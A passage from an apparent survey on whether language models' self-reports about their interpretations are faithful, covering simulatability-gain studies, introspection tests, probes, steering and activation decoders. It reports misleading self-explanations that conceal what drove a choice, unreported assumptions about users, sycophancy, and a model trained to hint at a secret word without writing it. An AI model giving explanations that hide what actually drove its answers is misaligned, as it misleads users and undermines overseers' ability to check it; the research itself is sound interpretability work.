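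Each later step lists the earlier entries it depends on, so a researcher can trace a result back to the interpretation it was based on. The system never deletes entries from the ledger. When a step is wrong, the system marks it as rejected or replaced and adds the new version below. Separate models check the steps, and before the system releases a final answer, one of them reviews the whole ledger for assumptions the main model made but didn't record.

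Morgensztern and colleagues state the main limit, which is that the ledger won't contain a choice the system didn't notice it made. A reviewing model with the same tendencies may miss it too. For the prompt about unemployment insurance, a ledger might record "country: United States" but omit that "coverage" has two meanings. A model also states the links between steps, so it can cite an assumption that a step didn't use. Changing an assumption in the ledger and rerunning the steps that cite it would show whether they depend on it.

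When the country matters and the user hasn't named one, Wang and Suresh recommend that ordinary chatbots ask, or state at the beginning which country the answer covers. They warn that constant questions would burden users, especially newcomers who don't yet know the official terms.

### Asking about unemployment insurance

Suppose researchers want to test reports on the prompt "unemployment insurance and its coverage". They run it 200 times without mentioning reports, and coders label the country, the audience and the meaning of "coverage" in each answer. The researchers then make copies of each conversation and ask one question in each copy, so that no reply can influence another. Two further questions go into new conversations. For the country, the questions could be:

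| Question | Where | What the reply can show | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Which country's rules did your answer use, if any?" | After the answer | Whether the model can name the reading | Rereading the answer is enough |
| "Which words or other features of my message, if any, changed the country you used, compared with what you would have written without them?" | After the answer, in a second copy | What the model names as the cause | A plausible guess looks the same |
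| "What in my message could have influenced the country you used?" | After the answer, in a third copy | Which cues the model considers possible causes | It invites the model to list cues that had no effect |
| "If someone sent you only this message, which country would you assume, if any?" | New conversation | Whether the model can predict its default | A single answer may differ from the default |
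| "Before you answer, say which country you are assuming, if any." | New conversation, together with the prompt | Whether the answer matches a reading stated in advance | The request may change the reading |

The researchers should also ask the first question with fixed options: the United States, another country, several countries, no particular country, and "I can't tell". They should shuffle the options so that a preference for whichever comes first isn't mistaken for a belief about the answer, and ask each question several times to check that the reports agree.

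They would compare replies to the first question with the coders' labels, and replies to the second with the results of counterfactual edits, such as translating the prompt or replacing "unemployment insurance" with another phrase. If a model names the English language as a cause as often in reply to the second question as to the third, it is probably listing possible causes both times.

Answering the last question requires a comparison with the original 200 answers. If 70% of those were American but only 40% are when the model has to state its assumption first, the request has changed the behaviour that the researchers wanted to explain. The change might be good for users, but reports collected this way would be weak evidence about the answers people normally get.

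Finally, the researchers take answers that begin "I'm assuming you are in the United States because you wrote in English", cut everything after that sentence, change the country to Germany and let the model continue. For comparison, they do the same with the sentence unchanged. If nearly all the altered versions go on to describe German rules, the stated country controls the answer. If many still describe American agencies, the statement had little influence. The researchers have to test the words "because you wrote in English" separately, by changing the language of the prompt, since the model may follow the stated country whatever reason comes after it.

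## Comparing the report with an outside reader's guess

A model that ended every English answer with "I assumed the United States" would often be right, even with no self-knowledge. In the jurisdiction audit by Wang and Suresh, 74.5% of English answers used American rules when the models had to give a single answer. Across the English and Chinese answers together, always naming the United States would be correct 38.5% of the time. Naming the United States after English questions and China after Chinese ones would raise that to 63.9%.

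Leaving out answers that are hard to label makes the problem worse. With no system prompt, 29.2% of the American models' English answers used American rules, but the share was 95.9% among those that settled on one country. If a researcher scored only these clear cases, a model that had learned to give the same one-sentence report every time could seem almost perfectly accurate.

An outside reader who also sees the answer will do better than both rules, because the agency names usually reveal the country. Asking which country the answer used therefore can't show whether the model's report adds anything to what the reader can already infer. The comparison needs a question that the prompt and answer don't settle, such as what the model would have done if the user had written in Chinese. The report "I assumed the United States because you wrote in English" implies that translating the prompt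 should change the country, and that replacing "unemployment insurance" with another English phrase should not. If readers predict the model's behaviour on edited prompts better after seeing the report, they have learned something from it that they could not work out alone.

### Simulatability gain

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this comparison into a measure. Readers predict the model's answers to altered questions, once without its explanation and once with it. If $A_{\text{without}}$ and $A_{\text{with}}$ are the shares they get right, the simulatability gain is

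$$G = A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}},$$

and the normalised gain is

$$G_{\text{norm}} = \frac{A_{\text{with}} - A_{\text{without}}}{1 - A_{\text{without}}}.$$

The normalised version is the share of the readers' errors that the explanation removes. It has the same form as Cohen's kappa, with the uninformed readers' accuracy in place of chance agreement. A value of 1 means that readers predict perfectly with the explanation, 0 means that it makes no difference to their accuracy, and a negative value means that it lowers their accuracy.

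Suppose readers have to say, for 100 edited versions of the prompt about unemployment insurance, whether the model would still use American rules. All numbers in this table are invented for illustration:

| Case | Right without the report | Right with the report | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The report correctly names the language | 60 | 72 | 12 points | 12/40 = 30% |
| The same, but the edits are easy to predict | 90 | 93 | 3 points | 3/10 = 30% |
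| The report wrongly blames the term | 60 | 50 | −10 points | −10/40 = −25% |

Chance limits how high the normalised gain can go. If the model's most common reading accounts for 85% of its runs on an average edited prompt, even a reader who knows the model perfectly can expect to predict only 85 of 100 single runs. If the reader got 60 right beforehand, the gain can't be expected to exceed 25/40, or 62.5%. Mayne and colleagues ran two models repeatedly and estimated this limit at 77.8% for Qwen3-32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. They measured gains of about 35% for both, so randomness explains only a minority of the remaining errors.

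In a test of readings, readers should also receive the coders' label for the original answer in both conditions. Otherwise the report may help only because it tells a careless reader which country the answer covered.

### What models' explanations add

Mayne and colleagues applied the measure to 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. Every question had two possible answers. Most questions came from real records and asked whether a patient has heart disease, an employee will leave, or a person earns more than $50,000. One of the seven datasets contained dilemmas about whom a car should hit. For each of 7,000 questions, the researchers found a similar one that differed in at most two features, such as the patient's age and sex. Five models, at least three of which were also among the 18, served as readers. Each reader was given the first question and the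 tested model's answer, then predicted that model's answer to the second question.

On average, explanations improved readers' predictions for every model. The gain ranged from 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and the normalised gain from 11.0% to 36.5%, so the best explanations removed about a third of the readers' errors. The normalised gain also varied widely between subjects, from 42.8% on diabetes to 6.0% on the moral dilemmas. For some combinations of model and dataset, explanations made no detectable difference or made predictions worse.

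Any sensible explanation might help a reader, whoever wrote it. To test this, the researchers replaced each model's explanation with one from a model of another family that had given the same answer:

| Family (top three models) | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
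| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

The models' own explanations were better than another model's in every family, by 1.7 to 4.3 points. But another model's explanation still gave readers 88% to 95% of the benefit, so most of what they learned was what any capable model would say about such a case. Only the small remainder might reflect self-knowledge. Some of it may come from reasoning that the model wrote before answering and other models never saw, though the Gemma models, which write no such reasoning, also had an advantage. In a summary of the work, Mayne, Kang and colleagues add that the advantage need not come from introspection, since a model may have learned facts about its own habits during training.

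Between about 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five readers predicted wrongly after reading them. The rate was 15.1% for the smallest Qwen model, 7.7% for GPT-5.2 and 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 could let a car kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue and explained that it would avoid intervening when the numbers were equal. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

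Cases like these, which suggest hidden bias, were not typical. In the income task, misleading explanations were more common when the second person had a different education or occupation, but not when race, sex or age differed. Mayne and colleagues conclude that the models mostly had trouble describing how they weighed the important features.

These tasks differ from a vague instruction in ways that probably favour the explanations. The prompt listed every feature that could matter, so the model only had to pick from the list. A user who types "unemployment insurance and its coverage" would not list features such as "language: English". The models also sometimes gave their explanation before the answer rather than after it, and an explanation written first can shape the answer.

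### People as readers

A model may gain more from reading an explanation than a person would. Hong and Roth (2026) tested both in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* Their 28 volunteers saw a yes/no question, GPT-4's answer and a follow-up question, and predicted how GPT-4 would answer the follow-up. They then predicted again with GPT-4's explanation available.

Participants' accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or roughly 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could easily be chance. Their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. In one case, an explanation compared the work of mail carriers with more dangerous jobs. A participant concluded that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous and changed a correct prediction to a wrong one.

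The two models that did the same task improved much more, by about 31 percentage points for the weaker one and 15 for the stronger. The models could decline to guess when they thought the answer didn't follow, so they may have improved partly because they were more willing to guess. Where people and a model judged the same items, their predictions agreed only about 60% of the time. Gains measured with model readers, including those of Mayne and colleagues, are therefore a poor guide to how much an explanation helps a person. The user in Leipzig who reads "because you wrote in English" may become much more confident about how the chatbot works but hardly better at predicting what it will do.

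### Models predicting their own changes

Researchers can also leave out the reader and have the model make the prediction itself. Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, asked seven models to change a question just enough to reverse their own answer. The questions had two to four features, such as age and education. The researchers ran the models on every possible combination, so they knew which changes would work and which of those was smallest.

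When the request didn't mention size, the edits nearly always worked (97.1% of the time on the income task), but they were far larger than necessary. Asked to turn a cheaper house into one it would value above $1.5 million, OpenAI's o3 chose the largest house available, with four floors, five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet, in 46% of cases. When asked for the smallest change that would work, the models changed too little, so their success rate on the income task fell to 36.3%. Across all three tasks, the models found the smallest working change in only 14.9% of cases.

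Unstable answers explain little of this. When the researchers reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, 91.4% of the model's failed edits failed under every wording.

Someone who asks a chatbot "What would I have to change for you to use German rules?" could get an equally unhelpful answer. "Add 'in Germany'" would certainly work, but like the four-storey house example, it doesn't show whether a subtler change would have been enough, such as writing in German or mentioning Leipzig once.

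Larger models may be better at this. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) had ten models from two families edit film reviews and pairs of sentences to reverse their own classifications. The success rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. But changing "terrible" to "great" would reverse almost anyone's verdict on a review, so a model needs little knowledge of its own habits to succeed. The experiment also didn't compare the models with an outside reader. When the researchers made the models name the decisive evidence first, the explanations became more convincing but less faithful: the edits were smaller and closer to what people had marked as important, but they reversed the classification less often.

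Javadov, Schoess and von Wangenheim (2026), in *I Don't Miss You, but I Do*, tested a situation closer to a missing country. They gave ten models that handle both text and images only one of two inputs, such as a film's plot summary without its poster. Each model answered and also predicted what its answer would be with both inputs. The researchers then supplied the missing input.

| Task | Median share of answers that changed |
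|---|---|
| Film genres | 70.1% |
| Maximum flow through a network | 34.4% |
| Driving scenes | 28.7% |
| Odd and even functions | 7.4% |

The models' median forecast of change did not exceed 9.6% on any task. The actual rate of change exceeded the forecast in 78 of the 80 combinations of model, task and missing input, and no answers changed in the other two. On film genres, a reader who predicted a change every time would typically have been right in about 70% of cases.

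Part of the gap comes from the method. A single added genre counted as a changed answer, and only one of the two compared prompts included the request for a forecast. The instructions also said that repeating the answer was normal if the missing input would add nothing. Removing that line for two models raised the median forecast on film genres from 10.3% to 32.0%. Under this and other alternative wordings, however, most combinations still showed more change than the models had forecast.

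Javadov and colleagues also gave the models both inputs and asked what each would have supported alone. On film genres, the models' answers implied that neither input alone would have been enough in 14.3% of cases, but the true figure was 38%. The models understated this joint dependence on all four tasks. Similarly, if a model's choice of country depended on both the use of English and the term "unemployment insurance", the model might attribute the choice to only one of them. A model might also say that knowing the user's country would not have changed its answer when it would have, though a missing country is a more obvious gap than a missing poster.

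### Does the model know more than another model?

None of these failures shows that self-knowledge is absent, because a model can predict itself badly and still do better than anyone else. Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, designed a test for this. It compares two models that have had the same chance to learn about one of them:

1. Train the first model to answer questions about its own behaviour, such as "What would be the second character of your output?"
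2. Train a second model on the same number of questions and answers about the first.
3. Ask both about the first model's behaviour on new kinds of prompt, without letting them write out any reasoning.

If the first model does better, it has information that the training examples did not give the second model. The researchers also ran the test in the opposite direction, so that one model's greater general ability couldn't explain the result.

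| Model being predicted | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama's behaviour levelled off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples, so more data didn't close the gap. In a further experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o to answer more like Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without telling it about the change. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

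The trained models also predicted how often they would give each answer. On one task, the average error in Llama's predictions fell from 23.0 points to 8.7. A second model trained on Llama's answers had an average error of 21.3 points. A model that could predict how often it would interpret an instruction in each way might truthfully report that it would have compared several countries in three runs out of ten.

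But these results give little reason to trust the explanations that chatbots ordinarily produce. Before the special training, the models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Even afterwards, they could not beat that guess on longer outputs, such as the sentiment of a film review they would write. In predicting whether a hint or a challenge like "Are you sure?" would sway Llama, Llama itself was right 74.5% of the time and GPT-4o, the outsider, 76.5%. This task is closer to explaining what led a model to a reading than predicting second characters is. Later experiments with models trained specifically to explain themselves have also found that they have some advantage over outsiders.

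### Similarity and simulation

Even without introspection, a model can predict its own answers better than another model can, because it resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. For example, if Llama predicts what a typical chatbot would say, and the typical chatbot it models is similar to Llama, its predictions of Llama will be more accurate than GPT-4o's, even though it used no information about its own state.

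Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, tried to remove this effect. They took pairs of sentences that differed in one word and measured which sentence each of 21 models gave the higher probability. They also asked every model which sentence was better English. For models $A$ and $B$, let $r_{AB}$ be the correlation between $A$'s stated preferences and $B$'s probabilities. Their test amounts to fitting

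$$r_{AB} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\,\text{similarity}(A,B) + \beta_2\,[A = B],$$

where $[A = B]$ is 1 if both are the same model and 0 otherwise. If models simply predict similar models better, only $\beta_1$ will be positive. Introspection would show up as a positive $\beta_2$, an advantage for the model itself beyond what similarity accounts for.

Song and colleagues found that a model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a near-twin that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. No correlation exceeded 0.25 in the grammar test, and a second experiment on predicting the next word had the same outcome. *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models* (2026) stresses that this conclusion rests on null results, and Song and colleagues accept that larger commercial models might behave differently. Their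 criticism of Binder's experiment holds either way, because Llama and GPT-4o are not near-twins.

Binder and colleagues favour the other explanation, self-simulation. Given the phrase "Near the summits of Mount", the model may internally complete it with "Fuji" and read off the second letter. This would explain why the models failed on long outputs, which they can't work through before giving the first word of their reply. This limit suggests that simulation would often fail for readings too, if the model settles on a country only well into its answer. Singh and colleagues accept that simulation passes the test for privileged access, but deny that it is introspection in their strong sense, because the model reproduces the behaviour without representing its own state.

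*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* proposes that the model must outperform any third party using no more computation. This criterion is harder to meet because the third party may prompt the model. Anyone who wants to know the second character of Llama's output can run Llama and look, which takes about as much computation as asking and is always right. Song and colleagues nevertheless cite Binder's result as evidence of privileged access in trained models. By their definition, stronger evidence would be a model that stated in one reply how often it adopts each reading of an instruction, since an outsider needs dozens of runs to estimate those frequencies.

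Their temperature experiment also controls for similarity. Each model judged its temperature right after writing a sentence, and also judged its sentences in a separate prompt that presented them as the work of an unnamed language model. The models were no more accurate in the original conversation than in the separate prompt, and accuracy was no better than chance.

The same design would work for readings. Researchers would ask the model what led to the American reading in the original conversation, then paste the prompt and answer into a new conversation, present them as someone else's, and ask again. Both answers come from the same weights, so greater similarity to the model can't explain a difference in accuracy. If the answer in the original conversation better predicts how counterfactual edits to the prompt change the reading, something other than the text and general self-knowledge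 must have contributed, although the change in the question's wording might also matter.

### An objection to testing faithfulness from outside

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that the usual faithfulness tests, in which researchers alter the input and observe the output, do not suit language models' explanations of themselves, for three reasons. The same model can answer the same prompt differently from one run to the next. A change that people would consider trivial, such as a missing comma, can alter the answer. And if researchers delete the words that an explanation cites, the model may use information from its training to give the same answer, or refuse to answer because the text has become unnatural.

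These are good reasons to distrust a single edit and a single run, but they count less against simulatability gain, which Herrewijnen and colleagues set aside in a footnote. Randomness and sensitivity to commas make the model harder to predict with or without its explanation. This reduces the possible gain, and repeated runs can measure by how much. Mayne and colleagues also avoided unnatural text by pairing real records instead of deleting words. Herrewijnen and colleagues concede that an answer that stays the same after the cited words are deleted can itself be a sign of an unfaithful explanation.

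The measure should also remain useful as models improve, unlike tests with planted hints. A model's answers will always depend on something in its input, so there will always be something for an explanation to help predict.

But an explanation's predictive value can't show where the explanation came from. A model trained on text saying that chatbots follow the language of the prompt can repeat that claim after every answer. If the claim is true of that model, it will help readers predict the model's behaviour as much as the same explanation would if it were based on the internal state that led the model to American rules.

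## Looking for the reading inside the model

Researchers have to look at a model's activations to check whether its report matches what happened inside it. Probes can detect signs that an instruction is ambiguous, but testing a report requires a probe that can distinguish between readings.

### Training a probe for the assumed country

For vague questions about public rules, researchers could train such a probe on the activations at the last token of each question, before the model writes anything, with the coders' country labels as its targets. They would set some questions aside to measure its accuracy. The usual choice is a linear probe, which computes

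$$\hat{y} = \mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{h} + b.$$

Here $\mathbf{h}$ is the list of activations, $\mathbf{v}$ holds one weight per activation, $b$ is a constant, and a positive $\hat{y}$ means "United States". The weights also define a direction, so researchers can add $\mathbf{v}$ to the activations to steer the model towards the American reading.

High accuracy shows that something in the activations goes along with the country, but it may be something trivial. If most of the American answers followed English questions, the probe only has to detect English. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, therefore places each probe's score between a floor and a ceiling. The floor is what simple features of the input already predict, and the ceiling is the best possible prediction from the whole input. The share of the gap that the probe covers is

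$$U = \frac{\text{probe} - \text{floor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{floor}}.$$

Suppose the probe identifies the right country for 80% of answers, while a rule based only on the language of the question gets 65%. Random sampling can produce different readings of the same prompt, so the highest achievable accuracy is below 100%. If the most common reading accounts for 85% of runs on an average prompt, the maximum is 85%, and the probe closes (80 − 65)/(85 − 65), or 75%, of the gap between the rule and that maximum.

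Even then, the model may not use what the probe detects, and Garg cites several earlier studies on this point. A model has to represent English to answer in it. A probe might predict the country from that representation, even if the American details in the answer came from something else, such as the phrase "unemployment insurance". To test whether the model uses what the probe detects, researchers have to change the activations along the probe's direction and see whether the answer changes.

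### Probes for who the user is

Most work of this kind concerns the user's identity. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained probes on Llama-2-Chat for a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They wanted to display these inferences beside the chat and let users change them. The reading probes were right 94–98% of the time. Their follow-up, *What Kind of User Are You?*, reported similar directions in several open-weight chatbots.

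The original probes were trained on conversations in which a language model played users of each kind. Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, objected that these simulated users revealed themselves mostly through stereotypes. To control what the user disclosed, they built 14,000 conversations from templates. They trained their probes only on introductions in which the user either named a group or gave no such information, then applied them to users who never named a group but asked about things like miso soup.

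For Gemma 2 9B, the probe predicted "Asian" in 7.4% of conversations without stereotyped topics and 98.8% of conversations with stereotypically Asian topics. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share rose from zero to 24.6%. But when the user asked a direct question such as "What is my race?", none of the three models named the stereotyped group in more than 2% of answers.

This looks like an assumption that models make but don't report, though the evidence is weaker than the percentages suggest. Before reading the activations, the researchers inserted the sentence "I think the race of this user is", which may have prompted a guess that the model had not made while answering. Some answers did follow the stereotype. When asked for a story about a festival from the user's culture, Llama described Korean street food and K-pop. But when Neplenbroek and colleagues steered the models towards "no information",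 answers to such indirect questions generally mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. The probe's direction evidently did not control those answers in the way its label implies.

In October 2026, Garg re-examined the 2024 probes by training a classifier only on short runs of characters and words from the same conversations. Its accuracy was 92–98%, almost the same as the probes'. Accuracy fell to 76–90% when the classifier was trained on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested on ones written by Llama-2-Chat, so it had partly learned one model's way of playing a role. Garg concludes that the original accuracies neither establish nor rule out that the model represents these attributes. The critique covers only the probes' accuracy, not the effects of steering along their directions.

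Probes for whether a statement is true did much better in the same analysis. After training on comparisons of numbers, they correctly classified 97% of statements about Spanish–English translations, while a classifier given only the words performed at chance. Researchers should test a probe for the assumed country in a similar way. They could train it on English questions about taxes, then test it on questions about food safety in several languages, where neither the topic nor the language reveals the assumed country.

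### Stated assumptions about what the user wants

*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy*, by Cheng, Sieh and colleagues (2026), comes closest to testing reported readings. It concerns whether the user wants reassurance or an honest assessment, which many personal questions leave unclear. Chatbots often reassure people who are in the wrong, which is known as social sycophancy. The researchers suspected that models assume users want reassurance, and prompted them to state their assumptions, a method they call Verbalized Assumptions.

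In one version, the model had to infer three possible "mental models" of the user, give each a probability and then write its reply. When a user asked about the application deadline for a research degree in Hong Kong, Qwen-2.5 7B gave a probability of 0.6 to a student, 0.3 to an educational adviser and 0.1 to someone with a general interest. These are different readings of the audience, much like those for unemployment insurance. In the other version, the model scored the user from 0 to 1 on nine dimensions. For a user whose boyfriend had deleted all their photos, GPT-4o gave 0.8 for seeking validation and 0.85 for seeking emotional support.

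Cheng and colleagues tried this on nine models, but the three smallest could not follow the required format. The other six, all now old, were GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro, two Llama models and two Qwen-2.5 models. On personal questions, "seeking validation" was the most common two-word phrase in the stated assumptions. On ordinary chatbot requests, the most common phrases were mostly about creative writing.

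Annotators found the models' guesses about users plausible. When shown a model's first, fifth and tenth guesses about a user, they chose the first more than 40% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, though the difference was significant only for GPT-4o and Gemini. They rated GPT-4o's guesses 4.3 out of 5 on average. But they could only judge whether a guess suited the question, so their ratings don't show whether the model relied on it.

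The statements also matched the replies to some extent. The higher a model scored the user's desire for emotional support, the more validation its reply tended to offer, with an average rank correlation of 0.62. But the model wrote its assumptions first, so they were in its context when it replied. Asking for the scores could even make replies more sycophantic, so part of the correlation may come from the statements influencing the replies.

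To look for the assumptions in the activations, the researchers averaged the activations over each prompt and trained 63 linear probes on two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Each probe predicted how one model had scored the user on one dimension. They measured success by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen high-scoring prompt above a low-scoring one. Guessing would give 0.5. Average AUC was 0.81–0.85 for the larger Llama and 0.72–0.81 for the smaller, depending on which model's scores the probes predicted. The researchers calculated AUC within each dataset so that a probe couldn't succeed merely by recognising the source of a prompt. Individual words may still have revealed much of the answer, as they did in the conversations that Garg examined.

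They then steered both models along the probes' directions at various strengths, and a judge model rated the replies from 1 to 5 for three kinds of sycophancy:

| Kind of sycophancy | Steering towards a user who wants support or is right | Steering towards a user who wants information or practical help |
|---|---|---|
| Offering emotional validation | rose | fell |
| Being vague or indirect | rose | no significant effect |
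| Accepting the user's framing | no clear effect | fell slightly |

Rank correlations between the strength of steering and validation were mostly above 0.89 in absolute value, which shows that the effect was steady but doesn't measure how large it was. Steering on one dimension, towards a user who wants an objective view, unexpectedly made replies more indirect. Cheng and colleagues suggest that a less objective reply may be more opinionated and therefore more direct.

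Steering along assumptions reduced sycophancy with little loss of quality. At the strengths tested, it lowered a separate model's ratings of the replies by at most about 10%. Probes trained directly on sycophancy also reduced it, but lowered quality by more than 50% in the worst case. Steering along assumptions had little effect on whether models corrected factual errors, perhaps because changing a model's assumptions about the user can't give it a fact it lacks.

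None of this shows that the models' statements are faithful. A direction can change behaviour without causing the behaviour the model shows unprompted. The results also don't depend on a model describing its own state, since 45 of the 63 probes predicted scores given by a different model. The smaller Llama's activations predicted the larger Llama's statements better than they predicted the smaller model's own. The researchers reasonably attribute this to the poor quality of the smaller model's statements, but it means that the best label for that model's internal state came from another model. A capable model describing what a typical user wants would produce the same pattern.

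Cheng and colleagues write that their results do not establish a unique internal state for an assumption, and that the directions may capture correlated features of language. In a stricter test, researchers would collect the replies first, ask the model about its assumptions in a separate copy of each conversation, and then remove the matching direction from the activations. If the model's reports are faithful, removing the direction should change the reply most where the reported assumption was strongest.

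### A compact vector for the model's beliefs about its user

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, built a single representation that researchers can both read and rewrite. They asked a model multiple-choice questions about the user of each conversation, covering 13 attributes such as gender, continent and income. From its answers they obtained a probability for every option, averaged over different wordings and orders. They then used two copies of the model:

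1. The first copy reads the conversation, and a matrix $\mathbf{A}$ compresses its activations at the last token into 128 numbers, $\mathbf{v}_{\text{user}} = \mathbf{A}\mathbf{h}$.
2. The second copy sees only a question about the user. A matrix $\mathbf{B}$ turns the 128 numbers into a vector, $\mathbf{B}\mathbf{v}_{\text{user}}$, which the researchers add to its activations.
3. Training adjusts the two matrices, and nothing else, until the second copy's answers match those the model gave with the conversation in view.

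The second copy isn't given the conversation, so the 128 numbers are its only source of information about the user. The original activations contain 32 times as many values, but probes trained on the 128 numbers scored within 4% of probes trained on the full activations.

To rewrite a belief, the researchers took the average vector for one group, such as women, subtracted that for another, and added the difference to the model's activations. They then asked the multiple-choice questions again. For Llama-3.1-8B, the results were:

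| What the researchers added | Answers that switched |
|---|---|
| Difference between compact vectors | 78% |
| Difference between raw activations | 21% |
| Random vector | 13% |

The edits were imprecise. When the researchers changed one attribute with the compact vector, answers about the other 12 attributes also switched 37% of the time on average. An experimenter who used this method to change the assumed country might also change the assumed income or education, and then couldn't tell which change had altered the answer.

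A more basic problem for checking a model's reports is that Holmov and colleagues define the belief as whatever the model answers when asked about the user. They train the vector to reproduce those answers and measure most of its effects on the same kind of question. If a model's answer "North America" were a confabulation, the vector would encode the confabulation and match the report perfectly. They acknowledge that the beliefs may depend on how they asked. They also give a few examples of the vector changing ordinary output, such as cheaper travel suggestions for a user with a low income, but examples can't establish how often this happens.

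The average vector gives a reason for caution. When it was decoded with probes, the default user of all three models tested came out as male, European and middle-income, though with low confidence. One of the three was Llama-3.1-8B, which used American rules in nearly half of its English answers in the jurisdiction audit. The prompts were different, so the findings don't contradict each other. But a model may well select "Europe" from a list of continents and still use American rules when it explains unemployment insurance.

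The same study shows how much probes depend on their training examples. For Llama, probes trained on examples in which users stated an attribute outright had a macro-F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, of 0.99 on similar examples but only 0.43 on real conversations. Here too, the labels for the real conversations were the model's own multiple-choice answers, so some of the drop may be due to those answers rather than the probes.

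### Turning activations into text

In the Transluce study *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) avoided this circularity by inferring a model's beliefs from what it does. They continued a conversation with a question such as where to renew a driving licence, then had a judge model work out which country the answer assumed. They call the result a revealed belief, and it is the same kind of evidence as a coder's label for a reading.

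They then trained a decoder, a copy of the model that receives activations from a conversation along with a question, such as what the model believes about the user's nationality, and answers in words. In real conversations with Llama-3.1-8B, the decoder named the user's actual gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model itself. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, so it was better at detecting what the model assumed than the user's actual gender.

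Tests on gender may overstate the decoder's advantage over asking the model, because developers often train models not to guess gender. When users' descriptions of themselves hinted at their country, occupation or religion, asking the 8-billion-parameter model worked better than using a decoder that had not been trained on related attributes. A model's report of the country it assumes may therefore be more informative than its report of the gender. But these users gave strong hints, while a user who types "unemployment insurance and its coverage" gives almost none.

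Revealed beliefs also proved hard to measure, because a follow-up question can create the belief it is supposed to reveal. When asked to write a story about the user, the Llama models nearly always made the main character female, whoever the user was. The researchers found only two requests that worked for real conversations, and only for gender in the smaller model.

The decoder can also identify a belief correctly without finding what controls the model's behaviour. A version that read a single middle layer and one that read every layer identified beliefs about equally well. The researchers then adjusted the activations until the decoder gave a different answer, such as Lebanon instead of Switzerland. This also changed the model's behaviour when they used the version that read every layer, but much less when they used the single-layer version.

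In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained similar decoders on a wider range of tasks, so that they could answer questions far from their training data. One decoder identified "tree" as the secret word of a model that had learned to hint at the word without writing it. *Predictive Concept Decoders* (2025) describes another decoder of this kind, which detects when a model has used a hint without reporting it. If it worked as well for interpretations of vague instructions, it could reveal an assumption missing from the model's own account.

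But *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) warns that a decoder can reconstruct the words around an activation and base its answer on those. Its answer may then not reflect anything the model inferred. This would be especially misleading for default readings. If the decoder is a copy of the model and recovers the words "unemployment insurance", it may answer "United States" because that is its own default. To check, researchers could give the decoder activations from similarly worded prompts that the model answers in general terms, and see whether the decoder still names the United States.

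Natural language autoencoders work without a question. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a Claude model together. The first, $V$, turns an activation into a short text, and the second, $R$, turns the text back into an activation. Training reduces the difference between the original and the reconstruction:

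$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \mathbf{h} - R(V(\mathbf{h})) \rVert^2.$$

If the text leaves out something important, the reconstruction suffers. After training, reconstructions captured 60–80% of the variation in the activations.

One of their cases involves something close to a reading of the user's message. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation that ended in Russian, the texts decoded from the activations described the user as a native Russian speaker well before the reply began. The user had mentioned vodka, but these descriptions appeared before that, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne". They later found training examples in which someone had translated the user's message into English but left the answer in the original language. If the model had reported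 "I assumed you speak Russian", it would have named the reading and perhaps the immediate cause of the Russian reply, but it could hardly have been expected to name the faulty training data.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer this method to asking the model afterwards, because a model asked later can draw new conclusions from the whole conversation. The first copy receives only one activation, but it is also a language model, and the researchers concede that it might infer more than the activation contains.

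Its descriptions also often contain false claims about the conversation, and further training did not make these noticeably rarer. For a passage about Korean historical records, it named a source that the passage never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more reliable than specific details, and claims that recurred at several tokens were more reliable than those that did not. For a vague instruction, repeated descriptions of an American user would therefore deserve more trust than a single mention of California.

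Decoders that answer questions have the same weakness, and they can build a false answer from the question itself. In the researchers' own tests, rewording a question changed scores by up to 10%. One decoder, when asked about a model's answer on bypassing electronic locks, produced a made-up explanation about memorable brand names.

### Following the steps of an addition

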